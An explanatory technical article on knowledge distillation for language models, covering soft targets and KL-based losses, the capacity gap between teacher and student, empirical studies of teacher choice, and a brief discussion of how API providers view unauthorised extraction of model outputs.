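# Choosing a teacher model for knowledge distillation, and detecting extraction of capabilities through an API

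## What distillation is and what the student can see of the teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and costs more to run. The student is the model someone wants to deploy, for instance on a phone or in a service that must answer quickly and cheaply. With language models, the method is no longer used only for compression. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) also lists merging several specialist models into one and teaching a model to do without extra context what it could at first do only with it.

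Distillation raises two practical problems. The first is how a developer should choose a teacher for a given student. The strongest available model is not always the best choice, because a student can learn less from a much stronger teacher than from one closer to its own ability (researchers call this the capacity gap). The second problem affects companies that sell access to a model through an API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests and receive outputs. Some customers may be collecting those outputs to train a rival model, and the company has to detect this and limit what they gain without shutting out customers who use the model for ordinary work.

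### Tokens, probabilities and losses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. To generate text, the software samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-token response therefore involves 500 complete sets of probabilities, but the reader sees only the 500 sampled tokens. The literature calls the teacher's complete set of probabilities at a position "soft targets".

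Training means adjusting the student's parameters so as to lower a number, the loss. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, a study of distillation during a model's initial training on large amounts of text, write out the three losses that matter here. The text loss needs no teacher. At each position in a real text, take the probability that the student gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative logarithm of it. This is the token's surprisal, high when the student did not expect the token. The average over all positions is the text loss, also known as cross-entropy:

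text loss = average of −ln p(actual next token)

The teacher loss puts the teacher's soft targets in place of the one correct token. It measures how far the student's probabilities p lie from the teacher's probabilities q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, again averaged over positions:

KL(q ‖ p) = sum over all tokens v of q(v) × ln( q(v) / p(v) )

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the text so far were "The cat sat on the":

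| Next token | Teacher, q | Student, p | q × ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.045 |
| moon | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.092 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.099 |

The KL divergence is about 0.099. Swapping the two models in the formula would give about 0.117, so authors specify the direction. The table shows forward KL, which weights each token by the probability the teacher gives it.

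If the real text continues with "mat", the text loss raises the student's score for "mat" and pushes "sofa" and "moon" down equally hard, since the student gave both 0.25 and neither came next. The teacher loss pushes "moon" down three times as hard as "sofa", because the student overshoots the teacher by 0.15 on "moon" and by only 0.05 on "sofa". The teacher loss therefore teaches the student that a cat might well sit on a sofa, which it couldn't learn from this one sentence about a mat.

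Some authors write the teacher loss as a cross-entropy with the soft targets, which is 0.901 in the example. Song and Zheng show that this equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which is 0.802 here. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence.

In practice developers usually mix the two losses:

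loss = (1 − a) × text loss + a × teacher loss

With a = 0.6 and "mat" as the actual next token, the loss in the example is 0.4 × 0.693 + 0.6 × 0.099, or about 0.337. At a = 0 the student trains on the real text alone, as in ordinary training, and at a = 1 it learns from the teacher alone. Lu and Liu tried six values from 0.2 to 1.0 for each pairing of teacher and student. Learning from the teacher alone generally did worse than a mix, and a lower a worked better with weaker teachers. They attribute this to a weak teacher's probabilities being less reliable, so that the student does better when it relies more on the real text. A trial that compares teachers at a single value of a may therefore favour the teacher which that value suits.

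### Where the idea came from

Distillation is older than large language models. In 2006 the best classifiers were often ensembles, which combined the predictions of hundreds or thousands of models and were too big and slow for a search engine or a handheld device. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, compressed such ensembles into smaller, faster models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called their version "distillation" and argued that it works because much of what a classifier has learned is in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers, which a label doesn't include. For example, a good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

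When the teacher gives one answer a probability near 1, the probabilities of the other answers are so close to zero that they hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the raw scores of both models (the logits) by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. At T = 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 from the table become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Flattening also reduces the teacher's influence on the student by a factor of about T², so they multiplied the teacher loss by T² to restore its balance with the text loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still includes this factor in the standard formula, though Lu and Liu leave the temperature at 1, where it makes no difference.

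Their best-known test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. Part of that gain may have come from reduced overfitting, since the small network trained on labels had no protection against it and almost any such protection would have helped. That makes it harder to explain the result of another experiment, in which they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single output setting, which they tuned on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the test set's 3s. All its information about 3s came from the small probabilities that the teacher had assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

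### Three levels of access

All of this assumes that the developer can read the teacher's probabilities. Developers can do this if they run the teacher on their own machines, whether the model is their own or one whose weights another company has published. They record the probabilities of all tokens at every position, or only those of the most likely tokens if storage is limited. The literature calls this white-box access, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates white-box distillation as the most data-efficient form when the developer has unrestricted access to the teacher.

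With text-only access, the developer sends prompts to the teacher and gets back responses. The student then trains on the text loss, with the teacher's responses in place of real text. This is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training a model to reproduce given examples. When the examples come from a teacher, it is also called sequence-level distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual procedure for reasoning tasks. The developer starts with questions whose answers are known. For each question, the teacher writes a reasoning trace (the working that leads up to an answer) and then the answer. The developer discards the responses with wrong answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest, both trace and answer, token by token.

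Text carries less information per token than soft targets do. In the example above, the student would see only "mat". The developer could find out that "sofa" came second, and how close it came, only by sending the teacher the same request many times. In a long response, the same preceding text hardly ever comes up twice, because each sampled token changes what follows. The advantage of text is that any student can train on it.

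Both kinds of material share a weakness if they cover only text that the student did not write. Once deployed, the student has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng describe a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution does not include that step, so it does not show how to continue from there. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token, is meant to fill this gap. A common score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's. If the student had written "moon" in the example, the score would be ln(0.10 / 0.25), about −0.92, and training would make "moon" less likely. To calculate this score, the developer needs the teacher's probability for a token that the teacher did not choose, but not the teacher's complete set of probabilities.

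### What a commercial API returns

A commercial API normally returns text without probabilities. Some providers used to offer log probabilities (the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token) as an option. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, from July 2025, explained how to switch them on for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several leading models now lack the option. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, does not support it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, a guide to using Claude models through OpenAI's software, lists the request for log probabilities as "Ignored". The evidence for Google is weaker. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on the company's forum, a developer reported that these two models returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had,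 and asked Google to clarify.

Without the teacher's token probabilities, an API user cannot score the student's text token by token, so the standard on-policy methods do not work, as *SODA* (2026) points out. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines one substitute, which is to judge the student's attempts against the teacher's written responses. This feedback rates each response as a whole, so it loses much of the detail in a token-by-token score.

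Even the text is incomplete. Companies with reasoning models typically obscure the full reasoning from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. An outside student therefore sees mostly the finished answer and little of the working that Kajitsuka and colleagues' procedure relies on.

Probabilities would often be of little use to an outsider anyway, because model families use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat "sofas" as a single token while another splits it into "sofa" and "s". A teacher with the first tokenizer gives a probability to "sofas", but a student with the second has no entry for it, and the two models' positions no longer line up from that word on. The KL formula compares probabilities entry by entry, so it can't be applied when the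 entries don't match. Kajitsuka and colleagues cite this mismatch and the secrecy of proprietary models as the reasons training on text dominates when the aim is to pass on reasoning.

Researchers have tried to match probabilities between models with different tokenizers, with mixed results. One method in Song and Zheng's survey regroups the teacher's probabilities by the characters that the student's tokens represent. It is exact only under certain assumptions, and in one test on program code it broke the student's indentation until the researchers excluded the indentation positions from training. Another analysis in the survey compared the scores of longer stretches of text as well as those of the tokens that both vocabularies share, and this addition made the student worse in all three pairs of models tested. For most purposes, a developer who wants to match probabilities should look for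 a teacher with the same tokenizer as the student.

### Distillation with and without permission

Companies routinely distil their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, which it describes as a faster, lower-cost distilled model for voice applications. Lu and Liu observe that recent industrial models rely mainly on text written by a teacher, even though a company working with its own teacher could train the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised if it takes place inside a company or under an open model's permissive licence. Under that definition, authorised distillation can involve access to anything from a model's inner activations to only its inputs and outputs.

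Extraction is the collection of a model's API outputs to train another model, in violation of the provider's terms. The Forum calls it adversarial distillation, and other sources call it a distillation attack. These terms come from companies that sell access to models and want to protect them, but the Forum also identifies a risk to the public, because a copy can acquire a model's capabilities in areas such as programming or chemistry without the model's safety measures. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused China-based companies of industrial-scale extraction. Their advisory still recognises distillation as a legitimate and useful technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

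A developer who fine-tunes a student on text from a licensed teacher minimises the same loss as one who took the text against the provider's terms, and with equal data and computing power the two students come out equally good. The text is the same whether or not its use was permitted, so a provider that wants to catch extraction has to look at how customers request outputs. But the Forum concedes that every collection method it lists also has benign uses. A customer who asks for thousands of worked solutions to mathematics problems may be training a competing model, writing a textbook, or checking the marking in a school's homework software.

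## Choosing a teacher whose full probabilities are available

Models often come in families of several sizes with the same tokenizer, so a developer who wants to match a teacher's probabilities can usually choose among several. The largest costs the most to run, and in several experiments it produced a worse student than a smaller teacher did.

### Twenty-four teachers, one student

In the most direct test, Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers from scratch, combining four sizes (0.7B, 1.7B, 3.8B and 8B, where B stands for billion parameters) with six amounts of text, from 10 billion to 300 billion tokens. Each teacher then helped train the same 1.7B student model on 50 billion tokens. All the text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Lu and Liu compared each resulting student with one trained on the same text in the same order without a teacher.

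Two of their measures matter most here. In-domain perplexity measures how well the student predicts unseen FineWeb-Edu text. It is e raised to the power of the text loss, so a perplexity of 12 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Downstream accuracy is the average score on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as science, common sense and reading comprehension. The table gives the improvement over the student without a teacher, in per cent, at the best mixing coefficient a (the weight of the teacher loss) for each measure. The first number in each cell is for in-domain perplexity and the second is for downstream accuracy.

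| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −2.9 / −0.5 | −1.4 / −0.4 | −0.4 / −0.8 | 0.3 / 0.9 |
| 30 billion | −1.2 / 1.3 | 0.5 / 1.4 | 1.9 / 2.6 | 3.2 / 4.3 |
| 50 billion | −0.3 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 3.4 | 3.9 / 3.2 |
| 80 billion | 0.1 / 0.9 | 2.0 / 1.8 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 4.3 / 3.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.4 / 0.7 | 2.3 / 1.9 | 3.9 / 3.3 | 4.2 / 3.2 |
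| 300 billion | 0.9 / 1.5 | 3.3 / 4.3 | 4.3 / 3.5 | 4.0 / 2.8 |

Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the downstream gain fell from 4.3% with the 1.7B teacher to 3.5% with the 3.8B and 2.8% with the 8B, although the 8B model was easily the best of the three on the same benchmarks. The 8B teacher gave its largest downstream gain after only 30 billion tokens, and further training made it a less useful teacher even as it became a better model. A 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens still raised the student's downstream accuracy by 1.3%, although it was smaller than the student and was trained on less text. A teacher with the same size and number of training tokens as the student, differing only in its random seed, gave a gain of 1.5%.

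In-domain perplexity follows the teacher's strength more closely. For the three smaller teacher sizes, it improved with every increase in the teacher's training, while for the 8B teacher the improvement levelled off at about 4%. When a was high, the results for all four sizes fell on nearly the same line, so the teacher's own perplexity was enough to predict the student's gain. This did not hold on 11 other collections of text, including news, program code and court cases, where a smaller teacher often helped the student more than a larger one with lower perplexity. A developer who picks the teacher with the lowest loss on the training text may therefore miss the one that helps most on other text.

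Both the models and the gains are small. The student without a teacher averaged 40.1% on the benchmarks, where guessing would score a little under 30%. An improvement of 4.3% is therefore about 1.7 percentage points, and only about 0.6 points separate the 1.7B teacher from the 8B at 300 billion tokens. Lu and Liu also chose the best a using the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, which favors lucky runs. When they chose a single a for each teacher across all their measures, the downstream gains from the three larger teachers at 300 billion tokens were 3.2%, 2.8% and 2.8%.

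The order changed again when they trained the student itself on 300 billion tokens, with the value of a fixed at 0.2. The 3.8B teacher then produced the largest gain, 3.4%, compared with 3.1% for the 8B and 1.0% for the 1.7B. The experiments are good evidence that the strongest teacher need not be the best one, but poor evidence that a teacher should be the same size as the student. In any case, the 1.7B teacher that won the main comparison scored 43.2% on the benchmarks, more than the student it helped to train, so a developer who already had that teacher would deploy it instead of training the student.

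Lu and Liu also looked at where the student gained and lost by checking whether the actual next token was in the teacher's top ten predictions, and in those of the model trained without a teacher. For about 68% of tokens it was in both top tens, and distillation changed almost nothing. For 2–5% it was only in the teacher's, and the student's perplexity improved by 30–40%. For another 2–4% it was only in the other model's, and the student's perplexity got 55–65% worse. The text loss limits this damage. With the weakest teacher, in-domain perplexity got 69% worse when the student learned from the teacher alone (a = 1), compared with 2.9% worse at a = 0.2.

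### Ministral 3

Mistral, a French AI company, had the same problem with larger models. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made models of 14B, 8B and 3B parameters by distillation. Mistral compared two teachers for pretraining the 14B model (the initial training on large amounts of text). One was Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24B parameters, and the other was the larger and much stronger Mistral Medium 3. The smaller teacher produced the better student across the company's benchmarks, even though total computation was not held equal and the larger teacher used more.

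In post-training, when models learn to follow instructions, the students instead learned more from Mistral Medium, so the company used a different teacher for each stage.

The pretraining comparison may be confounded, however, because Mistral made the 14B student by pruning Mistral Small 3.1, one of the two teachers. Pruning removed whole layers and the less important parts of the remaining ones, so the student began as a smaller copy of that teacher. This alone may have made that teacher easier to imitate.

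A teacher's version can matter as well as its size. In pretraining, a post-trained teacher produced a student much better at mathematics and programming than the same teacher did before post-training, with hardly any difference in factual knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, a teacher tuned to human preferences was always substantially better than one without that tuning, even after the student had its own preference tuning.

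*Ministral 3* reports that training on the teacher loss alone beat every mix Mistral tried, which conflicts with Lu and Liu's findings on the mixing coefficient. The teacher's strength may explain much of the difference. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the best a for downstream accuracy rose from 0.4 to 1.0 as the 8B teacher's training grew from 10 billion to 80 billion tokens, then fell to 0.8 at 300 billion. Another possible factor is that Mistral's students inherited weights already trained on a good deal of text.

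### Two fitted laws

Trying every available teacher is expensive, so researchers have looked for formulas that predict the best one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, proposed a simple rule based on size:

best teacher size ≈ 2.5 × student size

They derived it from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, then tested it by distilling the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 into 3B students. The 7B teacher, close to the predicted 7.5B, gave the best student. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student of the 7B teacher solved 8.1%, compared with 5.3% for the 13B teacher's student and 3.6% for the 70B teacher's.

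As at Mistral, pruning complicates the result, because each student was a pruned version of its own teacher. Pruning a 7B model to 3B removes a little over half of its parameters, while pruning a 70B model to 3B removes about 96%. The 70B teacher's student may have done worst because pruning had damaged it the most.

Teachers of similar size can produce students that perform differently. In a later version of the paper, they also made a 3B student from Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as large as Llama 2 7B but was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. That student solved 10.4% of the GSM8K problems and 18.5% of a set of programming problems, compared with 8.1% and 11.0% for the student of Llama 2 7B.

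Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, replaced the teacher's size with its loss. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, always with a = 1. A teacher's size and training tokens affected the student only through the text loss that the teacher reached. Their formula for the student's loss is:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L_alone))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

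Here L_S is the student's text loss after distillation, L_T is the teacher's text loss, and L_alone is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for students stronger than those used to fit it.

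The first term, L_T, is the loss the student would have if it copied the teacher perfectly. The rest measures how far it falls short. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens. The factor in square brackets depends on how the teacher compares with what the student could learn alone, and it approaches 1 when the teacher is much the stronger of the two. In that case the formula reduces to:

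L_S ≈ L_T + K / L_T^c₀

where K stands for the last factor. A stronger teacher lowers L_T but raises K / L_T^c₀, so beyond some point the student loses more than it gains. The next table shows this for c₀ = 2 and two invented values of K.

| Teacher's loss | Weaker student, K = 4 | Stronger student, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.14 | 2.82 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.6 | 3.16 | 2.38 |

The weaker student does best with the middle teacher, while the stronger student does best with the strongest one. In the simplified formula, the best teacher's loss is (c₀ × K)^(1/(c₀ + 1)), which falls as K falls. A developer who enlarges the student or trains it on more tokens should therefore look for a stronger teacher.

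Busbridge and colleagues treat the rule of 2.5 as a special case, which holds when every candidate teacher has been trained on the ideal amount of text for its size. Lu and Liu's results are consistent with this. For their 1.7B student, the rule gives a best teacher of about 4.3B. The 3.8B teacher was best for downstream accuracy when all the teachers had been trained on 50 billion tokens, but the 8B was best at 30 billion and the 1.7B at 300 billion. The best teacher was therefore between 1 and almost 5 times the student's size, depending on how long the teachers had been trained.

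The formula predicts loss on text like the training data, and Lu and Liu found that the teacher's loss was enough to predict the gain on that kind of text. Busbridge and colleagues report that benchmark scores closely followed loss in their experiments, but they trained on general web text, which they say is poorly suited to testing abilities such as reasoning. The formula is therefore a weak guide for choosing a teacher for mathematics or programming.

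It is more useful for deciding whether to distil at all. Given enough tokens or computation, ordinary training always caught up with distillation, though larger students needed more of either. If the developer has to train a teacher first and wants only one student, ordinary training is the better use of the same computation. Distillation is worthwhile when the student's training budget is moderate and the teacher already exists or will serve several purposes.

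### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the capacity gap: the student is too limited to represent what the teacher has learned, the two models' probabilities are too different, or the teacher is too confident. These explanations overlap, since a limited student also tends to have different probabilities from a large teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues proved that limited capacity can produce the effect in a simple mathematical model. For example, suppose the correct answer consists of two numbers, 4 and 3, and a model may only learn numbers whose squares add up to 16 or less. A weak teacher that can represent only the first number learns (4, 0), and its error, measured as the distance from (4, 3), is 3. A stronger teacher can represent both, but the limit forces it to shrink them to (3.2, 2.4), with an error of 1. A student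 that can represent only the first number learns 4 from the weak teacher, with an error of 3, and 3.2 from the stronger teacher, with an error of about 3.1. Fitting both numbers lowers the stronger teacher's total error but makes it less accurate on the first, which is the only one the student can learn.

They found the same pattern in small neural networks on an artificial task that mixed easy and hard cases. The student's results improved and then worsened as the teacher grew, and also as a teacher of fixed size trained on more data. Lu and Liu's 8B teacher likewise became less useful with further training. However, the proof depends on the stronger teacher getting worse at the easy part, and a large language model is usually at least as good as a small one on easy text. The proof therefore shows that limited capacity can cause a gap, but not how much of the gap in real language models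 it explains.

The evidence for mismatched probabilities comes from image classifiers. *A Good Teacher Adapts Their Knowledge for Distillation* (Qian, Le and Harandi, 2025) splits the teacher loss into two parts. One part contains the teacher's average probability for each class, such as the probability it gives "motorcycle" across all images. The other contains the differences between individual images, such as a higher probability of "cat" for a clear photograph of a cat than for one with a dog in the background. Students trained with only these differences did worse under large teachers, while those trained with only the averages did equally well whatever the teacher's size.

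They then changed the teacher. Before distillation, they briefly trained it to match the probabilities of an ordinary small student as well as the correct labels. The student in their main comparison had 0.28 million parameters and reached 69.1% accuracy without a teacher, on a test with 100 kinds of objects. These are its results with the smallest and the largest teacher:

| Teacher's parameters | Student's accuracy, unchanged teacher | Student's accuracy, adapted teacher |
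|---|---|---|
| 0.86 million | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| 27.2 million | 69.8% | 72.7% |

Adaptation removed the large teacher's disadvantage, even though it made the teacher less accurate in the case where Qian and colleagues measured this. The teachers had to be adapted to a small model. When they were adapted to a network about eight times the student's size, the student reached only about 70%. This is stronger evidence that mismatch harms the student than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the mismatch and the student improved. But adaptation also changed how confident the teacher was, and these experiments don't show whether the method would work for language models. The largest adapted teacher was also hardly better than the smallest, so a developer would have little reason to pay for it.

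The third explanation is that a very confident teacher's soft targets add little to the text. Entropy, the average surprisal when tokens are drawn from the teacher's own probabilities, measures how much they spread. Take two teachers and three possible next tokens:

- Teacher A gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with an entropy of about 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).
- Teacher B gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, with an entropy of about 0.61 nats.

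The student can learn from Teacher B that the second token is three times as likely as the third, but not from Teacher A, which gives them equal probabilities. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase Teacher A's entropy to about 0.57 nats, nearly as much as Teacher B's, but the second and third tokens would still be tied because equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature.

But a good teacher should sometimes have low entropy, such as after "The capital of France is", where it should be almost certain. A teacher is overconfident only if it is right less often than its probabilities imply. Busbridge and colleagues found that their teachers' confidence differed from their accuracy by only 0.4% to 0.6% on average, yet the capacity gap still appeared. The best temperature was 1, so flattening the probabilities did not help. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures helped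 in earlier studies because the models were trained on the same data many times, which was mostly not the case in this one.

Overconfidence is therefore a poor explanation for the gap in language-model pretraining, though it may contribute in image classifiers, which typically see every training image hundreds of times. Even so, when Busbridge and colleagues compared a small student with its teachers, the student matched them least well where the teachers were most confident, and the divergence grew as the teacher improved. Overall, the evidence favours the student's limited capacity as the cause, but the experiments that isolate a cause used artificial tasks or images.

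### Earlier remedies

The first remedies also came from image recognition. In 2019 Cho and Hariharan found that a large teacher could be more useful if its training stopped early. Lu and Liu's 8B teacher had its best downstream result at 30 billion tokens, which suggests that something similar can happen with language models. Retraining a large teacher for a shorter time is expensive, but a developer who has kept earlier versions of the teacher can try them by training only the student.

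In 2020 Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed teacher assistants, which are models between the teacher and the student in size. The teacher trains the assistant, and the assistant then trains the student, so the size gap is smaller at each step. A chain can contain several assistants.

Later tests were less encouraging. Qian and colleagues used a chain of assistants between a very large image classifier and a student 340 times smaller. The student reached 62.3% accuracy, compared with 61.5% when the large teacher taught it directly, but it also reached 62.3% with no teacher. The chain took about 700 minutes of computing time, compared with 126 for direct distillation. When the student was only 39 times smaller than the teacher, its accuracy was lower with the assistants (72.7%) than without them (75.6%).

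For language models, Zhang and colleagues put a 5B assistant between the 7B Llama 2 teacher and the 3B student, and the student got worse on all six benchmarks. They point out that the 7B teacher and 3B student were already close to the size ratio they predicted to be best, so an assistant might still help with a 70B teacher. A developer who can choose among several existing models will usually do better by distilling directly from a smaller teacher than by using a chain of assistants to distill from the largest.

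### A procedure for choosing the teacher and the mixing coefficient

None of the formulas is reliable enough to replace a trial. The following procedure keeps the number of trial runs small.

1. Train the student on text alone, with the planned number of tokens or a fixed fraction of it. Every candidate has to beat this baseline. If no suitable teacher exists and only one student is needed, stop here and spend the remaining computation on the student.

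2. Select three or four candidates with the student's tokenizer. One should be close to the student in size but better trained, one about two to three times as large, and one the strongest available. Include an earlier or a post-trained version of a promising candidate if there is one.

3. Estimate what each candidate costs to run. Training a student takes roughly 6 × N_S operations per token, where N_S is its number of parameters, and obtaining a teacher's probabilities takes roughly 2 × N_T, where N_T is the teacher's. For a 1.7B student, a 1.7B teacher adds about a third to the cost of training and an 8B teacher more than doubles it. Saving the probabilities on disk avoids paying this again for every trial on the same text.

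4. Run each candidate once on about a tenth of the planned tokens. Going by Lu and Liu's results, a reasonable starting value for a is 0.2 if the teacher is weaker than the baseline student, 0.4 if it is about equal, and 0.8 if it is clearly stronger.

5. Keep the two best candidates and try two more values of a for each, including 1.0 for a strong teacher. With three candidates this makes seven short runs, which together use about 70% of the tokens of one full run. Be careful with high values that look good early. In Lu and Liu's training curves a high a always lowered the loss faster at first, but with weak teachers it ended at a higher loss than a low a did. If the two leaders are close, extend both runs before deciding.

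6. Judge the results on the tasks the student is meant to perform, and keep a separate set of test questions for the final measurement. Repeat the baseline with another random seed to see how much scores vary by chance. If the difference between two teachers is no larger than that variation, take the one that is cheaper to run.

7. Choose again for post-training. Mistral's best teacher for pretraining was not its best teacher for the later stage, so the stronger candidates that lost in step 6 deserve another trial there.

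## Choosing a teacher from which only text is available

A developer who trains a student on a teacher's text can choose a teacher from any model family. But the formulas based on a teacher's size or loss are much less useful here, because they describe students trained to match a teacher's probabilities. Developers therefore have to rely on experiments, and in most of them the student learns from the teacher's reasoning traces.

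### Eleven teachers and five students

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far, covering all 55 pairings of 11 teachers with five students. The teachers were reasoning models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each teacher wrote solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. In each pairing, the student trained on the teacher's solutions, whether or not they were correct. Yang and colleagues did this with three sets of solutions from each teacher and averaged the results.

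The table shows eight of the teachers. The scores are average percentage accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500). A teacher's own score is its accuracy on the same problems.

| Teacher | Own score | Tokens per solution | Qwen-3-14B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-3-4B student | Qwen-2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
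| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 10,887 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 12,078 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 2,552 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 13,146 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 9,070 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 10,474 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
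| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 3,643 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 10,993 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

The smallest student, Qwen-2.5-3B, reached 34.2% with Qwen-3-8B as its teacher but only 29.6% with DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores almost nine points higher in math. The largest student, Qwen-3-14B, came within 0.3 points of its best score when DeepSeek-R1 was its teacher. But weaker students don't always do better with weaker teachers. The Llama student scored lower than every other student under all 11 teachers, yet its score with DeepSeek-R1 was within 0.1 points of its best.

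Choosing a weaker teacher is not a reliable rule either. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored second-lowest of the 11 teachers and was the worst teacher for all five students. Magistral-Small scored nearly the same, but its students did 8 to 15 points better. Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its students' results (1 if the two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated) averaged 0.23. It was 0.49 for the 14B student and about zero for the 3B student. The rank correlation between a teacher's number of parameters and its students' results averaged 0.01.

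Solution length was a better guide, with an average correlation of 0.53. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and the two GPT-OSS models wrote by far the shortest solutions, and they were the three worst teachers for every student except Qwen-3-14B. This may be partly because their students had less text to train on. Yang and colleagues gave every student 5,000 solutions, so a student of GPT-OSS-120B trained on about a fifth as much text as a student of Qwen-3-4B-Thinking. But length alone doesn't make a good teacher. Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, which is not in the table, wrote 12,571 tokens per solution and had an own score of 91.2%, but QwQ-32B was a better teacher for every student, with much shorter solutions.

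A teacher that has worked well for several other students is a good first candidate. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was within one point of the best teacher for all five students, and QwQ-32B was within 1.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that a teacher's usefulness is highly specific to the student, and they propose a score, the rank-surprisal ratio, to predict it before training, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Four of the five students and five of the 11 teachers belong to the Qwen family, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was also the best teacher for the Llama student. That student reached only 23.7% with Nemotron-Super, a teacher built on Llama 3.3.

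As in Lu and Liu's main comparison, a developer would do better to deploy a teacher than a student. None of the students, including the 14B one, came close to Qwen-3-4B-Thinking's own score of 87.3%.

### Programming, science and agents

Other groups have found the same for other subjects. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 solutions from each of three teachers and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. With mathematical training questions, the student averaged 44.2% when QwQ-32B was the teacher, 41.6% with DeepSeek-R1 and 30.6% with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Programming questions gave the same order. QwQ-32B was the better teacher even though DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model, ahead by 23 points on one of the science benchmarks. The three teachers also ranked in this order when Yang and colleagues trained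 a Qwen-2.5-7B student, so the result doesn't depend on one group's training set-up.

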